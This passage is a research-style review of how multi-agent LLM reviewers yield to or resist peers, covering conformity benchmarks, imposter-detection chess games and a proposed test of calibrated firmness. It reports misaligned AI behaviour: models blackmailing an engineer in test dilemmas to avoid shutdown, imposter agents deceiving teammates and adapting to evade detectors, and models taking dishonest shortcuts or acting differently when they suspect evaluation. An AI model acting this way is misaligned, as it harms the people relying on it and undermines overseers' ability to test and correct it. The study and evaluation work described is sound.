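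### Teaching cases or teaching reasons

Most of these methods train an agent on questions with known answers and test it on similar ones. There is some evidence that the effects carry over to different questions. After Persuasion-Balanced Training on trivia, the rate at which the large Llama model adopted misinformation on other question sets fell from 60.8% to 22.7%. But a reviewer trained to defend facts about football or car companies may still defend a database test when it should concede.

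Research on character training suggests caution about relying on examples of good behavior alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in tests that use fictional dilemmas, where they might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

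Training on dilemmas like those in the test could lower the score without making the model behave better elsewhere. Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, showed no such improvement. The developers would then have lost a useful warning sign even though most of the problem remained.

The most efficient training data was quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations matched the best result from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its principles, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

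For dissent, training on the test would mean using thousands of arguments in which a lone reviewer correctly refuses to approve a release. An agent could learn from them that lone reviewers are usually right. Developers could instead train it to advise people, such as an engineer who wonders whether to raise a concern for the third time, or a committee chair whose colleague won't accept an answer. Good advice would explain what should change in light of new evidence, when to record a disagreement and accept the decision, and when to take the disagreement to someone else. Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical misconduct rather than disagreements about facts, so we don't yet know whether training on such advice would make an agent firm in version A and willing to give way in version B.

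## How can calibrated firmness be tested?

A developer who trains an agent on advice about dissent still has to check whether the training improves how the agent behaves when peers disagree with it. Most existing tests show an agent a factual question along with its peers' answers and count how often it gives in. They don't cover other decisions an agent may have to make about a persistent objector, namely whether to ask a person for help or exclude the objector.

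### BenchForm

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built an early test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The tested agent answers under five protocols:

- **Raw:** it answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** six peers give the right answer first.
- **Wrong Guidance:** six peers give the same wrong answer first.
- **Trust:** the peers are right in earlier rounds, then agree on a wrong answer in the last.
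- **Doubt:** the peers are wrong in earlier rounds, then agree on the right answer in the last.

Nobody tells the agent which answers were correct. The largest models from five families lost an average of 23.5% of their correct answers under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. The loss was largest under Doubt even though the peers' final answer in that condition is right. Agents that had found this answer alone often rejected it, apparently because the peers endorsing it had been wrong before.

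The Trust protocol counts some sensible behavior as a mistake. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and has noticed that its peers, who always answer alike, were right five times out of five. A cautious estimate of their accuracy is six in seven (adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to their record). If they now disagree with the agent, and their errors are independent of its own, the probability that they are right is

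(0.2 × 6/7) / (0.2 × 6/7 + 0.8 × 1/7) = 0.60.

The agent should yield, but BenchForm would count this as conformity.

The number of peers who agreed mattered more than the length of their record. With Llama3-70B, losses under Doubt fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when three peers agreed on the final answer instead of six. Cutting the earlier rounds from five to one lowered them only to about 62%. With Qwen2-72B under Trust, a single dissenting peer raised conformity from about 30% to 40%, whereas allies made Asch's participants more independent. But the dissenting peer had been wrong in the earlier rounds, when the other five were right, so the agent had some reason to discount it. Weng and colleagues therefore changed how reliable the majority's opponents looked when they changed its size.

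BenchForm's results under Correct and Wrong Guidance correspond closely to receptivity and resistance. If an agent gives way equally often whether its peers are right or wrong, the two measures add up to 100%, however firm it is. Any excess over 100% is a rough measure of how well the agent tells good corrections from bad ones. The table applies this calculation to five of the models.

| Model | Resistance | Receptivity | Excess over 100% |
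|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.7% | 98.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 71.1% | 56.1% | 27.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.7% | 32.3% | −3.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 90.8% | 12.0% | 2.8 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 90.0% | 29.0% | 19.0 |

Qwen2-7B accepted nearly everything its peers said and Llama3.1-70B accepted very little, but they were about equally bad at telling when to give way. A test of resistance alone would rank the Llama model far ahead. Weng and colleagues treat fewer changes as better in their tables even when the peers are right, although they acknowledge that following correct peers can be useful. Their "independence rate" covers only questions that an agent answered correctly alone, so an agent that always ignored its peers would score 100%.

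### Is the agent following its peers or the text?

A model that adopts an answer its peers repeat may be responding to the repetition rather than to the fact that peers gave it. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, using six small open-weight models. After a model answered a question, they inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, then asked again. In one condition, the lines didn't mention any speaker.

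The models dropped 66.5% of their correct answers in this condition, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked them to double-check. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. The figure was only 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that didn't exist, so the models weren't reacting to just any extra text.

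When the unattributed lines were right, the models corrected 63.1% of their wrong answers. Adding their resistance of 33.5% gives a total of 96.6%. An agent that gave way at random would total 100%, so the models were no better than chance at telling right lines from wrong ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the wrong lines always asserted the mistake that the model already found most plausible.

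Hu and Qu recommend that conformity tests report what happens with no speaker, so that readers can see how much the peers add. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) instead uses as its baseline how often a model gives in to seven unanimous peers without identity labels, then measures how much labels or an ally change that rate.

### Existing tests of exclusion and escalation

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) comes closer to testing exclusion. In its benchmark, GAMBIT, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro choose chess moves together, and in some games one copy is an imposter that argues for weak moves. A chess engine measures how much each choice worsens the group's position.

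Groups without an imposter finished 198 points ahead in the median game (100 points are worth one pawn). Groups with the most effective imposters finished 284.5 points behind. When a weak but honest player took the imposter's place, the group still finished 91 points ahead. Without this control, nobody could tell whether the damage came from deception or bad chess.

In another setting, a separate detector read the discussions and silently expelled any agent it rated more likely than not to be the imposter. Groups then finished 262 points ahead. The detector removed the imposter in 89% of games and expelled only one honest agent across all 20. But none of the 14 main settings let it expel agents from a group with no imposter, or from one whose odd member was merely weak, so the results provide little evidence about wrongful exclusions in honest groups. The detector also decided alone, so these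 games don't test whether a deliberating agent can judge when to exclude a peer.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a game in which agents vote one another out. They win by reducing the group to a set size within a limited number of rounds, so the game rewards them for agreeing on a target whether or not that agent deserved removal.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores escalation, but for missing information rather than disputes between peers. An agent works on a task that lacks certain facts and can put questions to a simulated human. The benchmark measures precision, the share of its questions that were relevant, and recall, the share of the missing facts that it obtained. It combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

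score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks fifty questions per task may obtain every fact, but its low precision lowers its score. The same scoring would work for disputes. If a quarter of disputes need a person and an agent escalates all of them, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.25 and its score is 0.4.

No 2026 test seems to score an agent's decision to escalate a dispute with a peer, or to exclude the peer, based on whether the peer was right and sincere.

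### A proposed test

A test of calibrated firmness could use matched episodes that vary one factor at a time: whether the dissenter is right, whether it is sincere, or whether the tested agent can check its claim. This is a proposal that nobody has tried.

In every version of the software review, the dissenter could open with the same message, saying that a record vanished when its test ran the migration during a customer's edit. The facts behind the message would differ between versions.

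| | The migration loses records | The migration is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Sincere dissenter** | Has a sound test | Has a faulty test but believes it is sound |
| **Obstructor** | Has a sound test, but would object anyway because it has orders to delay | Knows its test is faulty, but hides this because it has orders to delay |

In half the episodes, the tested agent can rerun the test. In the other half it can't, because someone has deleted the copy of the database the test ran on. That makes eight versions of each story.

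When the agent can rerun the test, it should decide on the release by whether the migration loses records, regardless of the dissenter's motive. If it ships a faulty migration more often when the dissenter is an obstructor, it is judging the dissenter instead of the evidence. When it can't rerun the test, the opening message doesn't show which of the four situations it is in, so it should treat all four alike until later messages give it a reason not to. It will often need to ask a person.

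The discussion should last several rounds, because the difference between the dissenters appears only after someone replies.

An agent that listens patiently to a lone objector may still give in too quickly when it is the one objecting, so the tested agent should sometimes be one of the four reviewers who want to ship and sometimes the lone dissenter. As the dissenter, it would receive a sound test in some episodes and a faulty one in others. Its four peers would sometimes sincerely believe that the migration is safe and sometimes have orders to ship regardless.

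Some episodes should use scripted peers and others live ones. Scripted peers make the same moves every time, which keeps the matched episodes comparable. Live peers can answer an unexpected argument, which scripted peers can't, but a live dissenter may give in before the tested agent has to decide anything. Researchers should report how often this happens rather than drop those episodes without saying so. With eight versions, two positions and two kinds of peers, 25 stories would produce 800 discussions.

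If the agent excludes a peer during a test, the discussion should continue without that peer. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, 197 honest agents across 120 stories adopted a deceptive agent's answer in the last round, even though the deceptive agent had left before the discussion began. An agent could therefore exclude the right peer and still base its answer on that peer's false claim.

### What to score

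No single score would be enough, so the test should report several.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Resistance and receptivity | How the agent responds to wrong and right peers, reported separately for each position |
| Wrongful exclusions | The share of honest peers that the agent excludes |
| Missed obstruction | The share of obstructors that it neither excludes nor reports |
| Useful escalations | The share of its escalations that needed a person, and the share of disputes needing a person that it escalated |
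| Rounds used | The number of rounds before the agent decides or escalates |
| Stated-private gap | The share of rounds in which its stated answer differs from its private one |

These scores have to appear together because an agent can do well on some of them by always yielding or always holding firm. An agent that always yields, for example, uses few rounds and never excludes anyone, but it misses every obstructor. Each of these two baselines gets 100% on the sum of resistance and receptivity, and any agent worth deploying should score higher. As a third baseline, researchers could add a classifier like the one He and colleagues trained, to see whether the agent does better than a program that only reads the record.

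When a test counts missed obstruction, it should also record whether the group decided on time. An agent that answers an obstructor's objections and moves on has prevented most of the harm, even if it never reports the obstruction.

Researchers could find the agent's private answer with a separate query, as Mansuri and colleagues did, but they should put it to a copy of the agent and then discard the copy. Otherwise the question might make the agent reconsider, as GPT-4o often did when Hao and colleagues asked it again. Asking agents whether they conformed is less reliable. When Weng and colleagues did this, Llama3-70B reported peer influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B did so in only 7 of 260.

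### Most of the excluded agents may be honest

Suppose the tested agent faces 200 persistent dissenters, of whom 180 are honest and 20 are obstructing. It excludes 18 of the honest dissenters and 16 of the obstructors. (The numbers are invented.)

The agent caught 80% of the 20 obstructors and wrongly excluded only 10% of the 180 honest dissenters. But 18 of the 34 agents it excluded, or 53%, were honest. It made the right choice about 178 of the 200 dissenters (89%), while an agent that never excluded anyone would have made the right choice about 180 (90%).

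A test with too many obstructors can easily hide this problem. With 100 honest dissenters and 100 obstructors, an agent with the same error rates would exclude 10 honest dissenters and 80 obstructors, so only 11% of those it excluded would be honest. Researchers should therefore report the two error rates separately, so that developers can calculate how many of the excluded agents would be honest given the share of obstructors they expect.

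The test also needs enough obstructors to measure precisely how often the agent catches them. An agent that catches 16 out of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from below 60% to above 90%.

It also matters which honest dissenters the agent excluded. Suppose 45 of the 180 were right. If the 18 wrongful exclusions were spread evenly, the agent would have silenced four or five of those 45. If it excluded only dissenters with surprising claims, and those dissenters were usually right, all 18 could have been among the 45, and the group would have lost 40% of its correct warnings. The proposed episodes would reveal the difference because they vary correctness and sincerity separately.

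### What could make the results misleading?

The proposed test needs an answer key, so it can cover whether a migration loses records but not how much risk a company should take with them. For disputes about values, researchers could instead swap the two sides and check whether the agent treats the dissenter the same way. If four reviewers want to delay and the fifth accepts a small risk, the fifth should get the same hearing as a cautious dissenter among four reviewers who accept that risk. An agent that excluded every dissenter would also pass, so this check can't replace the other scores.

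Scripted obstructors may be too easy to recognize. In GAMBIT, a program that looked only at word patterns scored 0.99 out of 1 at detecting the first 178 imposter strategies. After the imposters adapted to evade such detectors, it scored 0.02 on the next 62. An agent that learned the phrases a script repeats would likewise do well on the test but badly against a new obstructor. The people who write the scripts should keep some strategies out of training and revise the others whenever agents start to catch them easily.

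Small changes to the procedure can have large effects, as Ni and Zou found when they hid agents' earlier answers. Le Mercier and colleagues ran chess games without an imposter and, just before the vote, showed each agent a report that nearly always said, correctly, that none of its teammates looked suspicious. Dissenters who had recommended the best move then joined the majority 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report. Some agents had taken a statement about their teammates' honesty as proof of their competence. Testers should therefore vary the wording and speaking order, and report the range of results as well as the average.

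Models may also recognize that they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, the model's behavior changed.

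Early evidence suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to one task telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden or dishonest shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's share barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The post calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task.

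*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a different pattern at OpenAI. All six models in the study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving it the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one shifted its performance in opposite directions. The line in the Fable experiment also hinted at an objective, which may partly explain its effect.

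In a test of firmness, an agent's wrong guess about what is being measured could affect the results more than its suspicion that it is being tested. An agent that thinks the test is about peer pressure may refuse every correction, and one that thinks it is about teamwork may accept them all. If some episodes called for accepting a correction and others for refusing it, an agent that always did the same thing wouldn't score well, but the test still wouldn't show how the agent behaves when it suspects nothing.

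Researchers can't rely on the agent's written reasoning to show whether it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A better check is to look at disputes from ordinary work whose outcomes are known and see whether agents listened to the dissenters who were right as often as the test predicted.
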